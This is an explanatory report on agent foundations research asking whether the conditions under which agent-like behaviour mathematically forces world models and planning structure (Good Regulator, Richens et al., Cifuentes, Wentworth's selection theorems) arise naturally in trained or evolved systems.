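# Do the conditions under which agent behaviour forces agent structure occur naturally in learned systems?

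## What the question asks

Some systems reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes across many circumstances. A chess program wins from many positions against many opponents, and a rat finds food in places it has never visited. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to work out in mathematical terms what an agent is, call this agent-like behaviour. The agent structure problem is the open question of whether a system that behaves this way must also have a certain internal organisation, called agent structure: a model of the world, a way of choosing actions by their predicted results, and a representation of what it prefers. Several mathematical results show that good enough behaviour forces parts of this structure, provided that certain conditions hold. The question in this report is whether training or evolution brings those conditions about,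 or whether they are only there to make the proofs work.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a web page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the problem, identifies this post as its origin. Garrabrant said he did not know what either term should mean, but he suggested one possible architecture, a program with a world model and a goal that searches over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He mostly doubted that any definitions would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the spirit of the question, but he thought that looking for them would help clarify the terms.

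An obvious objection is the look-up table, a policy that stores an action for every possible history and computes nothing. Suppose a system sees a 0 or a 1 at each of three steps and acts after each. Its table needs fourteen rows, with two for the first step, four for the second and eight for the third. Copying a sophisticated planner's choices into those rows makes the table behave exactly as the planner does for three steps, although the table contains no world model and no goal.

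Garrabrant did not accept the table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to produce one that behaves like an agent might be to search for it with something that has agent-like architecture. He therefore broadened the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to one's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables behaves like an agent, and the agent-like architecture would be in whatever picks it out.

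The longer version is easier to defend but less informative. The digger wasp *Sphex*, for example, is known for repeating the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Garrabrant wanted his notion of architecture to be wide enough to include evolution, so the wasp could satisfy the longer version even if nothing in its nervous system resembles a plan. For a trained neural network, "somewhere in the causal history" might likewise mean the training procedure or the engineers. Later researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether the structure is inside the system itself.

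### Behaviour and structure

The narrower question requires separating what a system does from how it does it. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* defines behaviour as a system's actions as a function of its observations, in the mathematical sense of a set of input-output pairs. These pairs don't specify how the outputs are computed. For example, quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list, but bubblesort swaps neighbours while quicksort repeatedly splits the list. Every computable function has infinitely many algorithms that implement it. Running time and description length, the number of bits needed to write a policy down, are properties of the algorithm. A function has at most a minimum of each across its algorithms.

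The distinction between agent behaviour and agent structure matters in practice because nobody tests a system on every input. Two systems can behave the same on every test and then differ on new inputs because their internals differ. Dovetail holds that a system with agent structure will also behave like an agent in new situations, but that agent-like behaviour on some inputs doesn't guarantee it on others. If it is mostly true that agent behaviour forces agent structure, an outside observer can measure a system's performance to bound how much of an agent it is. If it is false, some systems could perform well across a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects those to be less dangerous.

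### Selection theorems

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named the kind of result that would settle such questions. A selection theorem, roughly, identifies which "type signatures" of agent a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition will favour in some broad class of environments. Wentworth uses "type signature" to mean the agent's components, what passes between those components and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the underlying physical or computational system.

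His main illustration is the family of coherence theorems from decision theory. These show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The agent's components are a utility function and a probability distribution, and its inputs are observations and predefined bets. The underlying system only has to behave as if it had this structure. How well a representation works depends on the environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) points out that an agent that represents the world as an array of pixels would do well at Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs. The same representation can work poorly in other environments.

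Wentworth deliberately defined "selection theorem" loosely. A theorem can qualify by describing what the best policies have in common, without mentioning selection. The term therefore covers both claims about what a process favours and claims about what good performance requires, and recent mathematical work is mostly of the second kind. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the term for proofs that a system must carry predictive internal state if it has strong average performance on certain families of prediction tasks. Such results assume that the system already performs well. Using them to make predictions about trained or evolved systems requires the further premise that training or evolution produces that kind of performance on that kind of task.

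In 2022 Wentworth set out his own version of Garrabrant's problem. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof, and Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, explained what he would accept as a solution. The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model or the optimisation pressure grows. ("Robustly" was missing at first; Wentworth put it in after a reader noticed.)

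In the conclusion, the search process and the world model are both modules. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a subsystem that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan, but does not otherwise interact with the rest of the system. He does not mean running through all possible actions. The world model is also a subsystem with a narrow interface. It takes in observations and answers queries from the search process.

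This standard excludes results that show only equivalence of behaviour, so the coherence theorems don't count, even though Wentworth had used them as his example of a selection theorem a year earlier. The mathematical framework must also be able to represent the everyday world, which rules out environments with no hidden state. His standard for a disproof is even stricter. A proof may use any one framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof must work for all such frameworks, and it may not rely on bizarre environments that lack the regularities of physics, such as a finite speed of information.

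Readers proposed counterexamples. A virus released into a large population steers people towards coughing, and a computer with a single software exploit can take over machines across the internet, yet neither has a world model. Others in the discussion replied that neither is robust either, since immune systems adapt and engineers patch the flaw. One commenter described a more troublesome example, an algorithm that repeatedly samples many possible world models, scores each against the data, and adjusts its plan slightly in light of each, weighted by its score. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a system that first builds its best model and then searches, but its memory would not contain a model of the world as the system takes it to be. The commenter conceded that the algorithm needs more computation, and suggested that the interesting theorem would show that the most efficient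 version keeps modelling and planning separate. If so, the conclusion depends on a limit to computation as well as on performance.

### Altair's loose formalism

In early 2024, a team led by Alex Altair at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, made the fullest attempt to write the problem in mathematical notation. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, begins with an environment and a policy that take turns. The policy is any rule that turns past observations, and a goal if one is given, into actions, whether or not it has agent structure. At each step the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the action changes the environment's state. For simplicity, every observation and action is a single bit.

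The policy receives the observation rather than the state, so the setting allows for partial observability, where a policy sees only part of its environment's state. For example, a robot might be in a building with two junctions that look identical, but the exit is to the left at one and to the right at the other. A rule that chooses an action from the current camera picture alone must fail at one of the junctions, and the robot can do better only if it remembers how it got there. If it had a floor plan marked with its current position, it would have full observability and wouldn't need memory to find the exit.

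The environment class is the set of possible worlds in which the policy's performance counts. It could be all the training data for a machine-learning model, or a range of physical laws, and Altair wants it to be diverse. The policy class is the set of candidate systems. It should include look-up tables, ideal utility maximisers, rough approximations to them, and whatever algorithms real networks run. Each policy must be described with some internal structure, because a list of only its inputs and outputs would leave nothing to classify.

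Altair then imagines running every policy in every environment and giving each policy π a single score, perf(π, t), for how well it has done by time t. He leaves the score unspecified, though he thinks expected utility is the most natural choice. The later theorems generally measure regret, which is how far a policy's success falls short of the best possible policy's. Nayebi writes it as δ = 1 − V/V\*, where V is the policy's probability of success and V\* is the highest probability any policy can reach. If the best possible courier delivers a parcel in 80% of attempts and another courier manages 60%, the second courier's regret is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 0.25.

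A bound on regret over many tasks can apply to every task (worst-case) or only to the average across tasks (average-case), and the two kinds of regret can differ widely. Suppose the courier serves ten routes, performs as well as possible on nine of them, and always fails on the tenth. Its average-case regret is 0.1, which looks good, but its worst-case regret is 1, the maximum.

Altair now discards every policy whose score falls below some threshold r. Look-up tables survive this filter, since for any policy that performs well there can be a table with the same behaviour. He therefore also discards policies whose description is longer than n bits, on the reasoning that a table gains rows exponentially as time passes. What remains is the set

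POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }.

Two adjustments keep this set from being empty. The cap n must be large enough to include at least one policy with agent structure, because no very short policy will perform well. Altair also replaces r with δ, here the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal, because only finitely many scores are possible by any fixed time, and raising r without limit would eventually exclude every policy.

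The last ingredient is a function, struct, that gives each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent scores 1 and a look-up table perhaps 0. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function ε(t, δ, n) such that every policy left in the set satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

In words, somebody who knows how large a model is, how long it has run and how well it has performed could read off the least amount of agent structure it must contain. If ε came to 0.1, the model would have a degree of structure of at least 0.9. A function that always equals 1 would satisfy the inequality and guarantee nothing, so the content lies in how ε behaves. Altair hopes that it shrinks to zero as the running time grows and performance approaches the ideal. (His printed formula sends δ to infinity along with t. As δ is a gap from ideal performance, the intended limit must be δ going to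 zero.)

Altair notes that none of this is yet a conjecture, meaning a statement with a truth value that somebody could try to prove. He has specified only what kind of object each symbol stands for, and has not defined the environment class, the performance measure or, most importantly, struct. He also says that the limit might not exist, because a whole family of policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure at all, and that a proof of this would be just as exciting. He lists other forms a theorem might take, such as that any policy that does better than average has some agent structure, or that agent structure is formally undecidable.

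Another item on his list is that policies which perform well end up containing a model of their particular environment, and there has been real progress on this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to generalise to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, treat the need for a world model as one component of the agent structure problem. They calculate how much information an optimal policy carries about the world, but make no claim about what form that information takes inside the system. These results fall well short of what Wentworth asked for, because a world model in these theorems is information sufficient to predict what follows from an action, to within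 some error, and it need not be in a separate module.

### The left-wall rule

Altair's simplest example shows how much depends on the choice of environments. The environment class is all mazes without loops, and the score records only whether the policy ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" always succeeds, because the walls are all connected and a walker who follows them eventually passes through every corridor.

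The rule passes all of Altair's filters. It performs perfectly, can be described in one line, and keeps working in mazes of any size for as long as it is run. But it predicts nothing, compares no options and represents no preference. Even this very large class of environments did not force agent structure, because the mazes all share the one feature that the rule exploits.

Small changes to the set-up can make wall-following fail or do worse than another policy. If the mazes may have loops, the wall-follower can circle a free-standing block of wall forever. If the score counts steps over repeated runs through the same maze, a policy that draws a map on the first run will beat the wall-follower on every later run. Like the conditions in a selection theorem, these changes limit how well a policy can score without agent structure, but they don't make the policy itself any more of an agent.

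Some organisms, like wall-followers in a maze, succeed by following a simple rule. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, discusses how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The bacterium tends to keep swimming while the concentration rises and to tumble into a random new direction when it falls. This works well enough in its surroundings and requires little more than comparing the current concentration with that of a moment ago.

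### What it would take for a condition to be natural

Conditions strong enough to force agent structure are easy to find if they don't have to meet any other requirement. In the extreme case, Garrabrant noted, one could define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, which would make the implication trivially true. For this reason, after asking under which conditions behaviour implies structure, Altair also asks whether those conditions "formally encapsulate a naturally occurring condition".

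He does not define the phrase, and researchers have tended to rely on intuition. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues requires goals to be written in a formal language called linear temporal logic. Harwood and colleagues remark that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and use reward maximisation instead, the standard way of framing goals in reinforcement learning. But a condition can be standard in a field without describing anything that happens to the systems the field builds, and nobody wrote a reward function for *E. coli*. A more useful test is whether training or evolution tends to produce the condition without anyone arranging it for the sake of a proof. That test involves three separate matters.

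One part of the question is whether actual systems meet the condition, which is a matter of measurement. If a theorem assumes that regret stays below some level on every goal up to a given depth (the number of sub-goals that a system must achieve in sequence), the assumption fails if the system does worse on even one of those goals. *World Models in Pieces*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. If that is right, a theorem that requires such reliability does not apply to any system in such an environment, however capable.

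Another question is whether the learning process pushes systems towards the condition. A system might meet it by luck, or because its designers built and tested it for exactly those tasks, and in either case we could infer little about the next system. Training may also push a system towards the condition without getting it there, if regret falls with every round but ends up above the level the theorem requires. Forecasts about future systems depend more on this push than on how close today's systems are to the condition.

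The last issue is whether the conclusion still holds when a system meets the condition only approximately. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, but real environments are often partially observable, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes act at random, though the world model that can be recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. Nayebi replaces the worst-case bound on regret with an average. In Altair's notation, the issue is how ε behaves near δ = 0. If ε rises gradually as performance falls short of the ideal, a system with small failings must still have most of the structure, but if ε jumps straight to 1, the theorem covers only perfect systems.

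The answers can differ even for a single theorem. There might be no trained system that satisfies the exact condition, while training still lowers regret and the guaranteed structure fades only gradually as regret rises. The theorem would then be informative about real networks even though none of them satisfies its premise. But we may learn very little from a theorem whose premise many systems satisfy if the tasks are as forgiving as a maze without loops.

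## The theorem that general competence requires a world model

The idea that good control requires a model is older than the agent structure problem. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their result is now called the Good Regulator Theorem.

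In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator sees the state of a system and acts, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they are scattered as little as possible. If it sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the scatter by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. It might still choose at random between actions that have the same effect, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action is then a fixed function of the system's state, which is all they mean by a model.

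The definition of a model is too broad. Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees in any weather when its vent is shut, but its temperature follows the weather when the vent is open. The best regulator always keeps the vent shut. This constant policy counts as a "model" of the weather because it is a function of the weather, assigning the same action to every kind. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) makes the same point about constant policies and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that reveals little about models. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise objects that the definition applies even to systems that do not use an internal model. The theorem also assumes that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

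Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repaired the result by changing the task. His regulator receives information in two rounds. It decides what to store after the first round, and finds out which "game" it has to play only in the second. A scout, for example, might survey a valley in the morning and write a note, then have only that note to go on in the afternoon, when the party asks either where to cross the river or where to camp. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions and stores as little as it can. He also assumes a set of games rich enough that whenever two first-round observations imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best strategy differs in at least one game. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's states, given what it saw in the first round.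 Unlike the original theorem, this result describes what is inside the regulator, but it applies only to a perfect regulator that wastes no memory.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether a related result, for regulators that see only part of the system, would hold if the regulator aimed to minimise entropy. The difficulty is that several narrow distributions can combine into a wide one, so the best action in one situation depends on what the regulator does in others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves that it does, even when chance affects the outcome. The best regulator, if it has no unnecessary complexity, behaves as if it worked out the probabilities of the system's states and chose its action from those alone. Harwood points out that this result is about behaviour, not structure, and that a constant policy can satisfy it. One reader objected that a room thermostat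 controls temperature without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. Harwood replied that the set-up was a toy model.

Another way to rescue the idea is to treat the model as something an observer attributes to the regulator. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that many artificial creatures perform tasks with apparently no model, but show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having one. This makes the claim more general, but we learn less from it about the regulator itself.

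Richens and colleagues criticise the Good Regulator Theorem on the same grounds, and their 2025 theorem defines a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error. A transition probability is the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem covers the remaining case, deriving the world model from a policy and its goals.

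### What the 2025 theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action (the Markov property), and this probability never changes (stationarity). The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, which makes the environment "communicating". The agent sees the whole state.

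As Richens and colleagues say, these assumptions are standard in the mathematics of decision-making, but they exclude many environments. A kitchen with one egg is not communicating, because no action can restore the egg once it is broken. A machine that wears out also violates the assumptions. If the description of the state leaves out the wear, the transition probabilities change over time, and if it includes the wear, no action can return the machine to its original state.

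The agent is a deterministic policy that accepts goals. Given the same goal and the same history of states and actions, it always does the same thing. Its architecture and training don't matter, and it doesn't need to have consistent preferences or satisfy any other axiom of rationality.

A simple goal specifies which states or actions are wanted and whether they are wanted now, at the next step or eventually, with no deadline. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is the goal depth. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal consists of two sequences joined by "or", each with a depth of three. People disagree about whether anything outside a proof has goals of this form.

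The last assumption is that the agent is competent enough that, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could reach. This is a worst-case bound on regret, so it covers nearly hopeless goals as well as easy ones. If the best possible policy succeeds once in a million attempts on average and δ is 0.1, the agent must average at least 0.9 successes in a million.

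### How the proof works

Suppose a robot stands at a line and throws a ball at a basket, and the ball goes in with probability P. An observer can estimate P without watching any throws, by giving the robot goals and looking at its first move for each one.

For each goal, the robot can either step left and then make at most k baskets in N throws, or step right and then make more than k. It can't miss on purpose, because the goal specifies the throwing action and the environment determines whether the ball goes in. After each throw the robot has to get back to the line, which it can always do eventually because the environment is communicating and there is no deadline. The highest possible chance of success is therefore the binomial probability of at most k baskets in N throws if the robot steps left, and of more than k if it steps right.

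With ten throws and P = 0.3, the robot faces these choices:

| k | Chance of at most k baskets (step left) | Chance of more than k baskets (step right) | Perfect robot | Robot with regret of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

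A perfect robot steps right until k reaches 3 and steps left from then on. It switches at the median number of baskets, which is always within 1 of the average, N × P. The observer divides the switching point by the number of throws and gets 3/10, which in this case is exactly P.

A robot with regret of up to 0.5 may step left when k is 2, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. It may step right when k is 3, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. So it first steps left when k is 2, 3 or 4, and the observer's estimate will be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Its choices are less informative than the perfect robot's, but they still confine P to a fairly narrow range.

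In the general proof, let k\* be the first value of k at which the agent chooses "at most k". The regret bound implies that the number of successes is k\* or less with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and k\* or more with at least the same probability. This lower bound is one half for a perfect agent and one third for δ = 0.5. Because so much of the probability lies at or beyond k\* in each direction, a version of Chebyshev's inequality implies that k\* differs from the average number of successes, N × P, by at most √(NP(1−P)/(1−δ)). Dividing by N gives an upper bound on the error in the estimate of P.

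It remains to convert throws into goal depth. Each throw takes up two sub-goals, one for reaching the line and throwing and one for the result. The opening step takes up one more, so N throws make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Writing P̂ for the estimate, we get the bound in the theorem:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

An observer can repeat this for every combination of state, action and next state, and the estimates together form a complete world model. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that satisfy the assumptions.

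The example also shows why the proof needs a worst-case bound. Suppose the robot handles every goal perfectly except the one with k = 0, where it steps left by mistake and has a 3% chance of success instead of the possible 97%. The observer, who looks for the first step to the left, would conclude that the ball never goes in. One bad failure can therefore ruin the estimate, even if the robot's average regret is low.

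The theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small number of them, about as many for each transition as there are tries. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that there are small sets of simple tasks for which any agent that can perform them knows enough about the world, in principle, to perform any other task. But each goal is very long when written out in full. A goal with 25 tries lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, more than 33 million in all, as a separate alternative.

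### How accurate the world model must be

Suppose that an agent has regret of at most 0.1 on all goals up to depth 51, which allows 25 tries. For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound is

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.105,

so the estimate must lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. This is a rough model, and improving it takes much longer goals. Because n is under a square root, reducing the error by a factor of ten requires about a hundred times the depth. For an error of at most 0.01, the agent would have to keep its regret below 0.1 on goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals in a row.

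Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with regret of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, must have an equally accurate model if it maintains that level up to depth 451. But if its regret reaches 1 on even one of the goals, meaning that it always fails at something possible, the bound becomes infinite at any depth. (In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, small agents with such failures still yielded fairly accurate models, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.)

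The formula overstates the error for very good agents, because it has to hold for all values of P, n and δ. With 25 tries, a perfect agent's switching point gives P to within 0.04, but the formula allows an error of 0.1 when P = 0.5. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Rare events are a more serious limitation. If P = 0.01, with the same depth and regret as before, the error is at most

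√( 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (50 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.021.

This is smaller than 0.105 but still twice the probability itself, so the agent's choices could be the same as if the event were impossible. Better performance doesn't help, because an event with a probability of 1% has a 78% chance of not happening in 25 tries. Even a perfect agent would therefore bet on zero occurrences, just as it would if the event could never happen. According to the formula, reducing the error to a tenth of the probability requires a depth of about 22,000. An agent can thus satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned about rare events, even those that matter a great deal.

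### What it means for an agent to contain the model

The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes the information, but not that the agent uses the information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or that the information is in any particular place. An observer may have to ask a great many questions to recover the model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so checking 25 values of k for each would take 50,000 questions.

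The theorem therefore covers look-up tables too. A table with a row for every goal and every history could satisfy the regret bound, and an observer could then recover the transition probabilities from its rows, even though the table computes nothing. In a neural network, the activations determine the policy, so they must also carry this information, though possibly in a scattered or convoluted form.

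Still, the theorem gives us more than an interpretation of the agent's behaviour, because the recovered probabilities must be close to the true ones. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had particular beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs may be unrelated to the real world, and Richens and colleagues note that one could assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts completely at random. They also describe a variant of their own theorem for agents that are competent according to their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the world, in which case the same procedure recovers that picture.

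Even with accurate transition probabilities, an agent generally can't tell which of two features of the environment influences the other if both change together at each step. It doesn't need to know this to achieve new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in the environment.

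### Agents that care only about the next step

When n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that the most short-sighted agents don't need a world model, so the missing bound isn't just a weakness of the proof. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the agent's first action, the agent can be optimal at all of them even if its policy implies no bound on any transition probability.

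Suppose our robot gets a single throw and can aim at a near basket or a far one. To choose perfectly, it only needs to know that it is more likely to score in the near one. It would make the same choice whether its chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have the same effects. No choice is wrong there, so any set of optimal choices is compatible with that environment, and the probability of a given result could be anything from 0 to 1.

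The throwing game with several sub-goals is different because the robot has to bet on the result of an action before taking it. Even with one throw, it may have to choose between "step left, then score" and "step right, then miss". The better choice depends on whether P is above or below one half. With more throws, the robot has to compare P with other fixed numbers, so its choices reveal how large P is, not just which action is best.

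The second theorem covers only depth-one goals that are due at the next step. A goal such as "eventually reach the kitchen" also has a depth of one but has no deadline, and neither theorem establishes what an agent must know to be good at such goals.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes extended the 2025 theorem in three ways. The first allows the agent to act at random, provided that its regret is below one half. The limit is needed because the robot could toss a fair coin to decide whether to step left or right. The chances of success on the two sides always add up to 1, so the robot would succeed half the time whatever P is. Its regret on these goals would never be more than one half, yet its behaviour would contain no information about P.

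An agent with regret below one half must favour the likelier side whenever the difference between the two sides is large enough. The observer now looks at the probabilities with which the agent steps left and right, and finds the k at which the more probable step changes. With N tries, and with L standing for the natural logarithm of 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ), the error is at most

√(2P(1−P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

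For 25 tries and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.19 when P = 0.5, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. When P = 0.01, it is about 0.087, compared with 0.021. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit. Cifuentes thinks it reasonable that randomness weakens the result, and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A well-known randomised test relies on fairly simple arithmetic facts, while the efficient deterministic method draws on deeper mathematics.

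The second extension allows partial observability. Surprisingly, the same bound applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the robot is blindfolded and doesn't know where it is. It can wander and throw at random, and eventually it will have thrown from the line N times. Because there is no deadline, this works as well as any other method. The only choice that matters is the first step, and the robot still needs information about P to make it well.

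This depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states of the environment, so that the robot can succeed without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the theorem fails if the goals refer to observations instead. For example, when every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. This extension may therefore not apply to real systems, which often have limited time and must be able to recognise when they have reached their goals.

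The blindfolded robot also shows that the proof requires little skill from the agent in the original, fully observed setting, where random wandering would also be optimal after the first step. The proof derives a world model from the agent's ability to judge odds rather than its ability to navigate.

Cifuentes's third extension shrinks the family of goals the agent must be competent at. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, but a deterministic agent's policy also reveals the transition probabilities if the agent is competent at goals with only two. For example, the robot might choose between making r baskets in a row and missing s times in a row, where the chances of success are P^r and (1−P)^s. With P = 0.3, a perfect robot would choose one basket (a chance of 0.3) over four misses in a row (0.24), but three misses in a row (0.34) over one basket. From these two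 choices alone, an observer can work out that P is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this kind in their experiment, but without Cifuentes's sharper bound.

For goals with two alternatives, the error shrinks as log n / n, whereas the bound in the 2025 theorem shrinks as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these are 0.046 and 0.1 at n = 100, and 0.0009 and 0.01 at n = 10,000. If the agent is imperfect, the proof requires δ below one half and goals about three times as deep.

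Allowing only two alternatives also makes the family of goals much smaller. In an environment with two states and two actions, Cifuentes's formulas give roughly 17 million goals of depth three, compared with roughly 2^4096 without that limit. The disadvantage is that long runs of the same result are very unlikely. A robot with P = 0.3 has about one chance in 7,500 of missing 25 times in a row, so an agent that learns from experience would rarely see it happen. To meet the bound on regret, the agent must still choose well between possibilities this unlikely.

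### Conditions to check in a real system

The theorem's assumption that agents are deterministic is mostly a convenience, since moderately random agents must also have a world model. But the conclusion does not follow for agents with only immediate goals. To apply the theorem to a trained network or an animal, we would have to check each of the following conditions.

| Condition | How far proofs have relaxed it | What to check in a trained or evolved system |
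|---|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change | Both Richens and colleagues and Cifuentes assume it | Do the probabilities stay roughly constant for as long as the system pursues a goal? |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Both assume it | Can the system recover from its mistakes and try again? |
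| The agent sees the full state | Cifuentes allows hidden states if goals refer to the true states | How much is hidden, and can the system tell when it has succeeded? |
| The policy is deterministic | Cifuentes allows randomness if δ is below one half | How random is the system's behaviour? |
| The policy accepts goals | Both assume it | Can the system pursue many different goals, or only one? |
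| Goals have several steps, offer alternatives and have no deadline | Cifuentes needs only two alternatives per goal | Do the system's tasks require it to judge the odds before it acts? |
| Regret is at most δ on every goal | The proofs need only some of the goals; Nayebi uses average regret for other families of tasks | Are there tasks of the relevant kind at which the system always fails? |
| The bound on regret holds up to a large depth n | Cifuentes gets greater accuracy from the same depth, but still needs deep goals | Over how many consecutive sub-goals does the system remain reliable? |

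## The view that training and evolution supply the conditions

The most optimistic view is that the processes that produce capable systems also push those systems towards the conditions, so nobody has to arrange them. Wentworth has developed this view furthest. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he returns to Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but only for evolved systems, among which he includes trained ones. He thinks the answer is yes for large systems that evolved in sufficiently complex environments.

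Wentworth has in mind natural selection, markets, and gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters to reduce its errors. All three keep what performs well, however it works inside. He argues that if a system has to control distant outcomes in many different circumstances, and has limited room to store instructions, it does best with a general procedure for making plans. His arguments are informal, and he hopes somebody will turn them into theorems.

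### What selection can find

Most existing selection theorems describe optimal systems, but Wentworth expects the important ones to describe optima that are "broad" and "robust". An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters do little harm. Natural selection reaches a design through a series of mutations, so it can't reach even a good design if all similar designs fail. Gradient descent has the same limitation. An optimum is robust if the system keeps working when its environment changes slightly. Real selection processes test systems on a limited sample of situations, and a system that relies on the peculiarities of one sample will tend to fail on the next.

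Wentworth's first reason to expect agents is that systems need to be robust. Suppose there are 1,024 possible strategies. Finding the best one takes ten bits of optimisation, because halving the options ten times leaves one. If the same strategy is best everywhere, selection can do all ten halvings in advance. But if there are 32 kinds of environment, each with its own best strategy, selection can only narrow the options down to those 32. That takes five halvings, and the system has to do the other five itself, using what it observes while running.

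Wentworth takes this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about learned algorithms that themselves carry out a search. He notes that his repaired version of the Good Regulator Theorem captures only part of the argument, because this version relies on a somewhat artificial memory limit and doesn't include a selection process.

However, a system can delay its decisions without searching. *E. coli* waits until it has measured the sugar, then follows a fixed rule. A table with 32 rows could handle the 32 environments. The argument therefore holds only if there are so many kinds of environment that a list of responses becomes unwieldy.

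In a comment on Wentworth's post, Edouard Harris suggested a natural source of such variety. When individuals compete, each one is part of the others' environment, so after a few rounds of selection most of the complexity an individual faces may come from its competitors. Variety would then occur naturally in evolution and in markets. Harris pointed out that training a neural network is selection without competition, although systems that learn by playing against copies of themselves are an exception.

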